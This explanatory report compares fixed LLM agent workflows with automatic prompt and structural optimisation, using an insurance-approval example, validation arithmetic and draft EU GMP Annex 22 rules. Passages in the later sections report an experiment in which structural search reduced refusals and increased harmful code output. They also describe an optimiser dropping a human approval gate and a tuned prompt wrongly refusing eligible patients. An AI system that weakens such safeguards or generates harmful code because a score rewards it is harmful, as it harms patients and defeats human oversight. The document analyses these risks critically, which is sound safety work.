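# Why high-stakes deployments keep fixed workflows for LLM agents, and what that leaves open to automatic optimisation

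## What an agent workflow is, and what it means to fix one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent is an LLM given a role, instructions and often tools, such as a database search, to carry out part of a task. When a task has several parts, developers combine agents with ordinary software and human checks into a workflow, an executable arrangement of steps that completes the task. Hospitals, banks and audit firms have long used something similar, the standard operating procedure (SOP), which is a written, approved sequence of steps that staff or machines must follow.

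Researchers have also built software that redesigns workflows automatically, a process they call structural search. The software adds, removes or rewires steps, runs each version on test cases and keeps the versions that score best. Organisations that use agents for high-stakes work often keep to a fixed workflow instead. Their experts approve its steps and links before use, and neither the agents nor an optimiser may change them afterwards. Some papers call this a "frozen topology".

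### Steps, links and settings

Developers can draw any workflow as a network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for optimising agent workflows, describes each node as a single action, such as a call to a model, a document search, the use of a tool or a validation check. Edges represent dependencies, where one step passes data, messages or control to another. The topology of a workflow is the set of steps or agents it contains and the connections through which they pass information or control.

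A node setting is anything that can be adjusted inside a step without changing the topology. The most familiar is the prompt, the written instructions an agent receives. Others are the worked examples in the prompt, the choice of model, the sampling settings that control how much its answers vary, the thresholds at which a step raises a flag, and the descriptions of the agent's tools.

Developers have a practical reason to settle the topology in advance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* that a main agent that organises the work by free-form prompting alone may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. A workflow puts agents whose outputs vary into a fixed control structure. Some of its nodes need not involve a model. A common example is the approval gate, where the workflow continues only if a person approves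 or a fixed rule is satisfied.

### An insurance-approval workflow

Health insurance is one example. A doctor wants to order a scan, a specialty drug or an operation, and the patient's insurer must approve it before it will pay. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on healthcare administration, reproduces both sides of this process. Clinic staff prepare the request and follow it through appeals if necessary. At the insurer, a nurse checks the request against clinical criteria and can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician.

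*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of deployed agent systems, describes a real deployment on the clinic's side. Its workflow consists of coverage lookup, medical-necessity review and risk identification. The agent completes each subtask on its own, but the order of the subtasks and the aim of each are fixed. This report's illustration adds a fourth step, in which a member of the clinic's staff must approve the request before it goes to the insurer. It also gives each of the first three steps its own agent, to show the links between them.

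Suppose the coverage agent checks whether the patient's policy covers the treatment and on what conditions. The necessity agent compares those conditions with the medical record. The risk agent lists anything that might lead the insurer to refuse, such as a missing test result. A nurse then reads the outcome and signs or declines.

In mathematical notation this workflow is a directed acyclic graph, G = (V, E). V is the set of steps and E the set of links. "Directed" means that each link runs one way, and "acyclic" means that no path of links leads back to where it started. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASPOB*, a paper on tuning the prompts of agents in such workflows, give the links an exact meaning: an edge from one agent to another means that the first agent's output enters the second agent's input. With v₁ for coverage lookup, v₂ for necessity review, v₃ for risk identification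 and v₄ for human approval, the example becomes:

V = {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄}

E = {(v₁, v₂), (v₂, v₃), (v₃, v₄)}

Each step runs once all the steps that feed it have finished. The notation also shows which outputs each step receives, which a list of steps does not. In this chain the nurse receives only the risk agent's output, and learns what the policy covers only if the agents in between pass it on. Adding the edge (v₁, v₄) would send the coverage finding directly to the nurse. Four steps in a given order allow six forward links, and so 2⁶ = 64 sets of links (some of them useless), even before anyone adds or removes a step. Fixing the workflow means choosing one of these sets.

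The graph is a simplification that cannot include a nurse sending a case back to the necessity agent, because that link would create a loop. Hong and colleagues allow an agent to retry or correct itself internally, but they exclude feedback loops between agents and leave conditional paths to future work. Many workflows in use have both. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the automation tool n8n, found conditional routing and repeated processing more common than simple one-pass pipelines. Model calls most often had control logic both before and after them (27% of cases). Results from acyclic graphs may therefore not carry over unchanged to the workflows that companies run.

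### Template, run graph and trace

"Workflow" can mean a design, one use of that design, or the record of that use. Yue and colleagues distinguish the three, which clears up much of the confusion about what an organisation fixes.

The template is the reusable design, which Yue and colleagues write as (V, E, Φ, Σ, A). V and E are the steps and links, as before. Φ (phi) holds the node settings, and Σ (sigma) is the policy that schedules steps and routes cases between them. A is the set of permitted activations or edits, which are the ways the structure may vary between runs.

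The run graph, which Yue and colleagues call the "realized graph", is the structure the system uses for one particular case. It may match the template or cover only part of it. For example, the insurance template might have a rule to stop after coverage lookup if the policy requires no advance permission. The run graph would then have one step for a patient with such a policy and all four steps for most other patients.

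The trace records, for each step of that run, the state of the system, the action taken, the result, and the time, model usage or money spent. For one patient, it might contain the query to the policy database, the three conditions returned, a failed attempt to open the medical record, a second attempt, the necessity agent's reasoning and the nurse's signature. Two runs on the same patient can have the same run graph but different traces, because a model may word its answer differently or reach another conclusion the second time.

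An organisation that fixes a workflow fixes the structural part of the template. Run graphs can then vary only in ways the developers specified beforehand, while traces can vary freely within those graphs. A workflow with a branch such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" is still fixed, because the rule is already in the template. Yue and colleagues class a system as dynamic when some of its structure is determined only at the time of use, for example when software adds a checking step after seeing an intermediate result. They also count a system as dynamic if it never adds a link but selects, case by case, which parts of a larger graph to activate. Such selection is close to ordinary branching, but a later choice by software determines the path instead of a rule in the template.

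*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction based on who controls the workflow's structure. In a fixed workflow, the developers control it, and each agent makes decisions only within its own step. The paper cites MetaGPT as an example, which turns the standard operating procedures of software development into a chain of agents with separate roles. In what the paper calls an automated workflow, a coordinating agent builds or adjusts the sequence of steps for each task. In an evolving workflow, the structure keeps changing as the system accumulates experience.

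These definitions don't depend on who designed the graph. A workflow whose topology an optimiser found by structural search still counts as fixed if experts approved the result and nothing alters it in use.

### Changing a setting and changing the topology

The insurance example shows where the line runs in practice.

| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Tell the necessity agent to cite a page of the medical record for each condition | Node setting (prompt) |
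| Put a newer model behind the coverage lookup | Node setting (model) |
| Make the risk agent flag a missing document at a lower level of suspicion | Node setting (threshold) |
| Send the coverage finding directly to the nurse as well | Topology (new link from v₁ to v₄) |
| Insert a second agent that checks the necessity review | Topology (new step with its own links) |
| Let requests with no flagged risk skip the nurse | Topology (new route around the approval gate) |

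Some cases are hard to classify as either structure or node settings. Suppose a workflow already lets requests that score above a certain confidence skip the nurse. Moving that cut-off doesn't change the workflow diagram, but it can change how many requests a person sees. Yue and colleagues count routing policy as part of the structure, so by their definition this cut-off is structural, while the risk agent's internal threshold is a node setting. An organisation that approves only the diagram would miss this distinction.

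A small edit to a workflow can also have a large effect. Hong and colleagues stress that agents in a workflow depend on one another's outputs, so a new prompt for an early agent changes the inputs of every agent downstream. If the coverage agent starts to summarise policy conditions in one line instead of quoting them in full, the necessity agent may reach a different verdict even though its prompt and the workflow's links are unchanged.

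Faults divide in a similar way. Chen and colleagues describe a research workflow in which a checking agent always sent its work back to an analysing agent, with no way out of the loop. The run cost $47,000, but with a proper limit on the loop it should have cost less than $50. Each step was sound on its own. The fault was in the topology, so a reviewer could have found it in the graph before the system ran. But Chen and colleagues also reviewed 783 reports of design faults in 13 widely used workflow frameworks, and only about a quarter described faults visible in the topology alone. The rest depended on how the steps behaved, such as what happens when two of them write to the same place at once. The count excludes complaints about the quality of the models' answers, so it doesn't measure how often an agent in a well-built workflow is wrong. Checking a graph cannot rule out wrong answers either.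 *Agentproof* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying workflow graphs before use, acknowledges that the tool cannot prove a model's output factual, since that depends on the model, the prompt and the context.

### The claim at issue

Hong and colleagues make the usual case for fixed workflows. They write that many high-stakes applications, including financial auditing, medical diagnosis and automated standard operating procedures (SOPs), require expert-validated topologies for compliance and auditability, and that changing the structure in such settings "may be infeasible or undesirable". They add that these workflows are "rarely modified in practice" because even a minor change may be forbidden or can set off costly revalidation, which means repeating some or all of the documented testing and expert review that showed the system was fit for its use. They conclude that adjusting the agents'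 prompts is the main way left to improve performance.

That argument combines several claims. "Infeasible" suggests that a rule or a budget prevents changes to the workflow, which can be checked against the rules and the costs. "Undesirable" is a judgement about risk, which an organisation might make even without a regulatory requirement. How often companies modify their workflows is a question of fact. The conclusion about prompts also assumes that a new prompt does not itself require revalidation, which is less obvious than it looks because of the dependence between agents that Hong and colleagues describe. Their paper cites other work for the claim about high-stakes deployments but offers no data of its own. Its experiments use public tests of question answering, programming and mathematics.

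People who accept that high-stakes workflows need some control still disagree about what to hold constant, and when. Four positions cover most of the ground:

- Experts approve the graph, and software may then tune the prompts and other settings inside it.
- The prompts and the model need the same protection as the graph, because a change to either can alter the outcome just as much.
- Software may search freely among structures before deployment, provided that experts then approve one and it stays as approved.
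- Agents may choose their own steps while they work, within limits that other software enforces, such as a spending cap or a compulsory human signature.

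## The case for fixing the workflow and tuning only inside it

Supporters of fixed workflows argue that the topology encodes the organisation's obligations, while prompts and other node settings affect only how well each agent does its job. Hong and colleagues want such workflows to be compliant, auditable and reproducible. Each of these is a separate reason to keep the structure fixed, and each places a different requirement on it.

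### Compliance, auditability and reproducibility

An approved procedure sets out who examines what, which checks are mandatory and who decides when the first reviewer is unsure. Joshi and Rudow (2026), in *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, turned an example hospital procedure into a fixed graph for reviewing a chatbot's answers to people who mention self-harm. A worker agent first judges whether an answer is medically safe. If it doesn't clearly find the answer safe, a triage agent sends the case to a risk agent, which checks for misinformation and danger to vulnerable users, or to a legal agent, which checks health-privacy and advertising rules. Cases that remain uncertain go to a person. A compliance officer can compare this graph with the written procedure and find any duty that has no step. The officer can also see a limit of the design, since answers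 the worker agent passes as safe never reach the legal agent.

A written requirement does little good if an agent can skip it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) discusses a check that must run before a system writes data. If a model directs the work, developers can only put that rule in its prompt, and the model may not follow it every time. A model that followed it in 99.5% of cases would still skip the check about 50 times in 10,000 payments. Adding more rules eventually makes things worse, because they compete for the model's attention. If ordinary code runs the steps instead, the check runs every time.

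A fixed graph also lets software check a rule before the workflow handles its first case. *Agentproof* examines every route through a graph, including some that could never occur in use, so it tends to raise false alarms. Its developers evaluated it on 15 policies they wrote themselves, inspired by outside standards such as the EU's data protection law. They acknowledge that they were unlikely to propose a requirement the tool couldn't express.

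Auditability means that a reviewer can later find out how the organisation reached a decision. Shanghooshabad (2026), of the bank JPMorgan Chase, gives the example in *FAOPs* of an agent that takes on a new client and carries out the identity checks. The bank must be able to show the steps the agent took, in order, the data and permissions it used, and the outcome. Shanghooshabad calls these "conditions of deployment, not optional qualities". If the sequence is fixed, an auditor knows in advance what the record should contain and can easily spot a missing identity check. If the agent chose its own steps, the auditor would first have to work out whether that client needed the check.

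Other developers build the record into the system. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, presents a design for healthcare billing that writes every decision to an append-only ledger, where software can add entries but cannot alter existing ones. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) describes a workflow with optional human review at intake, planning and the result, and more reviews for riskier work. Each task leaves plans, transcripts, test results and review records. The paper is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of what vendors think banks want than of what an auditor would accept. A fixed order makes the auditor's comparison possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is complete or true.

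Reproducibility makes it possible to compare one run with another. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) covers a system that works through audit documents in stages. The monitoring uses the amount of variation across many runs as a signal, which is useful when the correct answers aren't available. Suppose the stage that extracts evidence usually finds about 40 items in files of a certain kind and today finds 12. Staff know where to look, but if the stages had also changed since last month, the drop could come from the files, the model or the new structure. According to the paper, the method should carry over to insurance claims and medical records, though the paper does not test it there.

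Fixing the structure still leaves plenty to tune. Joshi and Rudow varied how many times each agent answers before the system takes a majority vote, without touching the graph. They used 112 test cases:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Cases sent to a person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 70% | 17.2 | 18 seconds |
| Fixed graph, one answer per agent | 88% | 0.2 | 12 seconds |
| Fixed graph, five answers per agent | 84% | 4.2 | 84 seconds |

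The logs also showed that most of the errors in which the system marked a safe answer unsafe came from the worker agent, so developers know where to start. The test is small and compares the experts' graph only with a single agent, so it cannot show that another graph would have done worse.

Supporters can add that a fixed structure need not reduce performance much. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), hand-built fixed workflows usually scored higher than ReAct, a method in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. ReAct also cost more than twice as much on average, and its tool calls often failed because the model wrote them incorrectly. But ReAct chooses its steps during the task, so the comparison doesn't show how well a workflow found by automatic search beforehand would have performed.

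### Four meanings of "infeasible"

When Hong and colleagues write that modifying the structure "may be infeasible", they could mean any of four things.

A rule may forbid changing the workflow, for example because an approval covers only one procedure and the organisation may have no authority to use another until the approving body agrees. More computing power or a better optimiser would not remove that restriction. What the rules for banks and hospitals require is a separate question. Even a strict ban on using an unapproved workflow would leave an organisation free to search for a better one offline and submit the result for approval.

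Validation may take too much work. Shanghooshabad describes how this work can spread in a large organisation. A bank may run thousands of agent procedures, many of which share steps such as looking up a client. When a shared procedure changes, SkillBase, Shanghooshabad's system for managing such procedures, notifies every workflow that depends on it, and each workflow needs a fresh review before it adopts the change. If 40 workflows use the same client lookup, adopting a restructured version in all of them takes 40 reviews.

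Some structural changes should be easier to approve. Shanghooshabad proves that developers can split a step that makes two outside calls into two steps that make one call each, without changing what the workflow does. But such a change wouldn't help an optimiser raise accuracy, because the workflow would give the same answers as before.

Trying candidates on live cases may be unsafe. Li and colleagues say that cost, safety and privacy often prevent agents from learning by acting in the real world, and that failures there are expensive because real situations don't repeat. In the insurance example, a bad candidate would be handling the request of a patient waiting for a scan. Developers can build a simulation instead, but Li and colleagues note that building one by hand takes a lot of work and covers a limited range of situations. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed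 let its agents explore without constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

Finally, automatic optimisation needs a reliable score for comparing workflows, and there may not be one. A compiler and tests can check a coding agent's work straight away, but the insurance team in Pan and colleagues' study learned of mistakes only later, through consequences such as financial losses or delays to a patient's approval. The team spent months collecting cases and having experts label them. If each round of search had to wait three weeks for an insurer's answer, 20 consecutive rounds would take 60 weeks. Another LLM could grade the outputs within minutes, but every team in the interviews that used a model as a judge also had people review its work.

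Only some of these arguments support fixing the structure while tuning the prompts. A misleading score distorts prompt optimisation as badly as it distorts structural optimisation, and an untested prompt can also harm a real patient. To justify treating the two differently, an organisation needs either a rule that restricts structural changes more than prompt changes or a good reason to think that a new prompt requires less validation than a new structure.

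### The number of candidates and the cost of testing them

The four steps of the insurance workflow allow 64 sets of links in a fixed order, or 543 if the optimiser may also choose the order. OEIS's *A003024*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, counts the directed acyclic graphs with a given number of labelled nodes. OEIS's *A003025* counts only those with a single starting step, which is closer to how most workflows begin.

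| Steps | All acyclic graphs | With one starting step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 543 | 316 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 16,885 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 2,174,586 |

The figures for all acyclic graphs come from a formula that builds each count from the smaller ones, starting with a(0) = 1:

a(n) = Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · C(n, k) · 2ᵏ⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ · a(n − k), summed over k = 1 to n

Every acyclic graph has at least one step that receives nothing from the others. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k such steps. Each of them may or may not link to each of the remaining n − k steps, which gives 2ᵏ⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ possibilities, and the remaining steps form a smaller acyclic graph among themselves. The alternating signs in the formula correct for counting some graphs more than once. For three steps, the total is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

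"Labelled" means the steps are distinguishable. If six steps were interchangeable, there would be only 5,984 graphs, according to MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph*. The labelled count applies here because swapping the coverage lookup with the human approval produces a different workflow.

These totals include many useless graphs, such as the one with no links. They also leave out loops and any steps that the optimiser might add or remove. No optimiser tries every graph, and the number of possible prompts is also large, since ten candidate prompts for each of six agents make a million combinations. So the size of the search space is a weak argument for tuning prompts instead of structure. The cost depends on how many candidates an organisation has to validate, and how thoroughly.

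Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a workflow makes errors in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same expression for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The organisation needs enough cases that a workflow with a 1% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through without a mistake:

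0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That requires 299 cases, all free of errors. Validating 20 candidates separately this way takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 cases. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each case, the work takes 1,495 hours, or about 37 full-time weeks.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the workflow will handle in use, that the reviewer recognises every error, and that the error rate stays the same, which it may not if a supplier updates the model. The figure of 299 also applies only if there are no errors. With one error, the organisation would need 473 cases to support the same claim. A workflow with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would therefore probably fail the 299-case test, because it has only about a 22% chance of completing it without a mistake.

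Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If all 20 had a true error rate of exactly 1%, and each had its own fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, each candidate would need 594 error-free cases, or 11,880 in total.

An organisation could instead reuse the same 299 cases for every candidate. That saves collecting new ones, but if experts have to judge each output, they still have 5,980 to judge. It could also search with a test that takes less work and validate only the winner on the 299 cases, which brings the number back to 299.

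The same arithmetic applies to prompts as to structure. Hong and colleagues allow each prompt optimiser 50 evaluations in their experiments. If each had to meet the 299-case standard, the total would be 14,950 cases. Tuning prompts requires less testing than changing the structure only if the organisation accepts a lighter test for a new prompt or validates only after the search ends.

### How an optimiser can delete a useful check

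A structural optimiser keeps changes that improve the workflow's score. *JudgeFlow* (2026), a typical example, finds a part of the workflow that performs poorly, has an LLM edit the workflow around it, and scores the new version on a set of tasks. Workflows with higher scores are then more likely to become the starting point for the next round. This works well for faults that appear in the tasks, but a safeguard against a rarer fault may look like a waste of money.

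In the insurance workflow, a nurse approves each request before it goes to the insurer. Suppose one request in 1,000 has another patient's record attached. The necessity agent reads the wrong record and finds that it supports the treatment. The risk agent finds no missing documents, because the record is complete. Only the nurse notices that the date of birth is wrong. Suppose also that the nurse's review makes no difference to any other request.

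An optimiser now compares this workflow, G, with a version G′ that leaves out the nurse. It tests both on 299 past requests. The chance that none of them has the wrong record is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%. In that case the two workflows get exactly the same score. If the optimiser also takes cost into account, it might rank workflows by

J(G) = S(G) − λC(G)

where S is the share of test cases the workflow gets right, C is the average cost of a case and λ (lambda) is the weight on cost. S is the same for both workflows and C is lower without the nurse, so G′ wins for any positive λ. If the clinic handles 40,000 requests a year and the nurse spends five minutes on each, the change saves more than 3,300 hours of work. It also sends about 40 requests a year to the insurer with the wrong patient's record.

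If the agents make no other errors, G′ has an error rate of 0.1%, so it also meets the 1% validation standard from the previous calculation. But that standard treats all errors alike, and 1% is far too loose a limit for an error this serious. The test set would need 2,995 requests to have a 95% chance of including even one such case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that reviewers of medical trials can't conclude from "zero events detected" that a treatment doesn't cause a suspected harm. They have to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm.

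An optimiser that ignores cost would score both versions the same, so a chance edit could remove the nurse's step. If the nurse sometimes declined a valid request, each refusal would lower the score, and the optimiser would favour removing the step.

The optimiser could also keep the nurse but let requests with no flagged risk skip the review. If most requests raise no flag, this would save nearly as much time as removing the nurse. But a request with a complete record belonging to the wrong patient also raises no flag, so it would skip the review even though only a nurse can catch the error.

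Developers can guard against this by forbidding the optimiser from changing the approval gate or by adding known rare errors to the test set, and people who favour structural search under controls would do both. But it is hard to know which steps need protection. Experts may have added a check years ago after a single incident that no test covers. Keeping the whole graph fixed preserves that check even if nobody remembers why it was added.

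There is experimental evidence that structural search can make a workflow less safe when its score doesn't measure safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the optimiser AFlow to improve a workflow for programming tasks, starting from a single answer-generating step that used the model Qwen2.5-72B. After 20 rounds of search, they tested the original and the best-scoring workflow on a separate set of requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% in the original to 5.6% in the new workflow, and the share of requests for which the system produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

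The original workflow had no safety check for the search to remove. The new workflow generated three answers independently, then combined them in a step that tended to favour the most detailed one. For a harmful request, this could mean choosing working malicious code over a harmless imitation. Telling the combining step to pay attention to safety lowered the harmful share only a little, to 77.5%. This was one workflow with one model that was weak on safety from the start, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital or a bank.

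The experiment supports the case against letting an optimiser restructure a workflow based on its score alone. It also suggests that expert approval may not be a sufficient safeguard. Shao and colleagues note that the new workflow looked innocuous, and experts who approved it from the diagram could easily have missed the problem. A fixed graph has a similar weakness in the insurance example, where the nurse receives only the risk agent's output. If a prompt optimiser rewarded shorter summaries, the risk agent might stop including the patient's date of birth. The nurse would still have to approve the output, but without the information needed to catch the error.

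## The case for fixing the prompts and the model as well

A prompt optimiser can make a workflow less safe without changing its graph, for example by dropping the date of birth from a nurse's summary. People who take a stricter view therefore conclude that the validated system includes the prompts and the model as well as the graph. In their view, if an organisation lets software rewrite the prompts after approval, it is running a system its experts never tested.

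### Why prompts count as part of what experts validated

The argument assumes only that agents depend on one another, which Hong and colleagues stress and people who tune prompts already accept. *MASPO* (2026), which presents another method for tuning several agents' prompts together, says that changing an earlier agent's prompt causes a "covariate shift", meaning that a later agent receives a different mix of inputs. Both papers treat this shift as a problem for the search, but it is also a problem for validation, because an agent's measured error rate is an average over the inputs it received during testing.

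Suppose the risk agent in the insurance workflow misses a problem in 1% of cases when the necessity agent sends it a full account, and in 10% when it gets a one-line verdict. Under the approved prompt, 90% of the accounts are full, so the risk agent's error rate is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

A new prompt makes the necessity agent briefer, and only 40% of its accounts are now full:

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

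Nobody has touched the risk agent's prompt, model or place in the graph, but the 1.9% in the validation file no longer describes it.

The purpose of tuning is also a reason to fix the prompts. Hong and colleagues define the score they maximise as a function of the combination of prompts, with the graph held constant. Tuning can only raise that score if prompts affect outcomes, so anyone who expects a large gain from a new prompt must also expect the system to behave differently from the one the experts approved. The new behaviour may well be better, but nobody can tell that from the old test results.

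*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), a trade-press analysis of AI rules for drug makers, describes a system's validated state as "a claim about continuity". Last year's test results are useful only if today's system is close enough to the one that was tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) lists changes that can break that continuity, including a new model version, an edited prompt template and an update to the documents the model searches. All of these can happen without any change to the surrounding software's code, so a company that tracks only code changes could miss them all.

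The strict view can match the amount of retesting to the change, so that correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt doesn't take as much work as approving a new system. A fixed acyclic graph helps because the only steps to retest are the one that changed and those that can be reached from it along the links. A new prompt for the necessity agent means retesting that agent, the risk agent and the nurse's review, but not the coverage lookup, since nothing flows back to it. A new prompt for the risk agent affects only that agent and the nurse's review. Loops make the graph less useful for this, because each step in a loop can affect all the others.

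### A new prompt that changes who is refused

Telling the necessity agent to cite a page of the medical record that documents each of the insurer's conditions seems like a harmless improvement. But an insurer might pay for a spinal scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. Most patients had their physiotherapy at the clinic, and their records have a page for each session. Others went elsewhere, and the only evidence in their records is a doctor's letter saying that physiotherapy didn't help.

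The original prompt asked whether the record as a whole supported each condition, and the agent usually accepted the letter. With the new prompt it often finds no page documenting the six weeks and marks the condition as unmet. The risk agent, whose prompt is the same as before, reports a missing document, and the nurse declines to send the request. Suppose the clinic compares the two prompts on 1,000 past requests that experts have already judged:

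| Where the patient had physiotherapy | Requests | Wrong decisions, old prompt | Wrong decisions, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the clinic | 900 | 54 (6%) | 18 (2%) |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 6 (6%) | 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 48 (4.8%) |

An optimiser that scores prompts by overall accuracy keeps the new prompt, since correct decisions rise from 94% to 95.2%. But if the 30 errors in the second group are all refusals of patients who qualify, the clinic now wrongly turns away nearly a third of the people who had physiotherapy elsewhere, even though the graph in the approval file is still accurate.

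Breaking results down by group would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to group patients by where they had physiotherapy. Ma and colleagues recommend tracking groups of related cases when testing LLM systems, because a single failed test is too fine a measure and an average over all tests is too coarse. *CASPER* (2026) builds on their argument and presents a method for prioritising tests after a change to such a system.

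The nurse's approval may not catch it either. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug maker that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of production faults. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months of ratings showed that one packaging site had never received anything above "medium", although some of its faults deserved a high rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile" that the packaging site's reports didn't contain. The cause was a new site rather than a new prompt, but the nurse similarly sees one plausible refusal at a time.

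### Written procedures and AI in medicines manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules give drug makers' written procedures legal weight. In the United States, 21 CFR 211.22(c) makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect the product. Drapeau reports that the Food and Drug Administration cited this rule in an April 2026 warning letter, after a company used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. 21 CFR 211.100 also requires staff to follow written production procedures and to record and justify any deviation.

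The quality unit approves the SOP, but an LLM agent carrying it out acts on a prompt that restates it. If an optimiser rewords that prompt, the agent's instructions can come to differ from the approved SOP even though the SOP is unchanged.

In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new AI annex to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The binding duties are in the EU legislation that the guide interprets, but inspectors use the guide to judge factories. The six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, depends on three terms. An application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, for example by accepting or rejecting filled vials. A static model, also called a "frozen model" in the glossary, has final parameters and does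 not adapt during use by taking in new data. A deterministic model gives identical outputs for identical inputs.

The annex covers only models that are both static and deterministic. Under the draft, LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications". An LLM with fixed weights is static by this definition, but it is excluded because it is not deterministic. It normally picks each word partly at random, so its answers vary. A manufacturer could reduce that randomness, but the LLM would still be out of scope because the draft excludes LLMs by name.

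The draft also rules out LLM workflows with a fixed graph for critical work in a drug factory, whether or not anyone tunes the prompts. Drapeau points out that the word "agent" appears nowhere in the draft, so an agent system has to be classified by its properties, and one built on an LLM counts as generative AI even if its steps never change.

Manufacturers may use LLMs in non-critical work if qualified and trained staff are responsible for making sure the outputs suit their purpose. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the international drug industry association IFPMA, gives the example of drafting text for regulatory reports, with trained staff overseeing the work.

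The provisions on change cover the model, the system around it and the whole process. A manufacturer should put all three under change control before use. It should document any later change to them and assess whether the model needs retesting. It should fully justify any decision not to retest. It should also have a way to detect unauthorised changes.

The draft doesn't mention prompts, and it defines a model by its weights, so a new prompt would presumably count as a change to the system rather than the model. Either a new prompt or a new link between two steps would still require an assessment. The draft therefore offers no basis for Hong and colleagues' assumption that an organisation may change prompts freely once it has fixed the graph, but it doesn't require a full retest after every edit. These provisions were written for the static, deterministic models in scope, and manufacturers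 using LLMs in non-critical work only "may" consider them.

Annex 11 of the GMP guide, which covers computerised systems, already requires a defined procedure for changing a system's configuration, and a prompt is easy to describe as configuration. GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates* reports that a proposed revision would require validation of configurations and interfaces in proportion to risk.

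Annex 22's rules on test data would also affect how a manufacturer uses an optimiser. Data used to develop a model should not be used to test it, and the manufacturer should record how many times it has tested on each set. If an optimiser chooses the best of 50 prompts on a set of cases, it has used those cases for development, and the chosen prompt needs to be tested on a fresh set. Hong and colleagues keep development and test cases separate in their experiments. Separation is harder to show for the model itself because, as Drapeau notes, a company using an outside provider's LLM may be unable to show that its test cases were absent from the training data.

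### The industry's reply and the European reconsideration

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 with about 1,300 comments on the annex, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes from a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). At the meeting, industry associations asked EMA to consider allowing LLMs in critical work under a robust risk-based framework. Paris (2026), reporting from an industry conference in *European GMP Regulations*, writes that many respondents to the consultation had made a similar request. They wanted the rules to depend on the model's purpose, how critical the task is and the controls in place, without a categorical ban on any technology. IFPMA called the draft's wording prescriptive and restrictive, and proposed building on ICH Q9, the international guideline on managing quality risks.

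The best argument for their position is that drug makers already validate processes that vary. Drapeau's example is cell-based potency assays, which measure a drug's strength through its effect on living cells. Laboratories measure how much the results vary, set acceptable limits and monitor the assay. If that is good enough for measuring a medicine's strength, identical outputs can't be a general requirement for safety. But the comparison gives weaker support to free prompt tuning, because a prompt is closer to the assay's protocol than to the random variation in its results, and a laboratory that rewrote the protocol would have to show that the new version worked.

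EMA has taken the comments seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its group of manufacturing inspectors, said in BioProcess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafting group would decide whether to replace the determinism test with one based on a model's impact and how far a manufacturer can reduce the risks. EMA then held a workshop, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed review by the drafting group on 1 July.

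The workshop questions listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* show that much was still undecided. EMA asked how guardrails (controls that block or catch bad outputs) can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether there are critical decisions that no combination of guardrails and human oversight can adequately safeguard. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics on the open day to speakers from industry and professional associations, so the presentations probably leaned towards ways of permitting LLMs.

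EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending the final annex to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and neither a final text nor the workshop report appears to have been published by early December. Excluding LLMs from critical work is still a proposal, and its drafters are reconsidering it.

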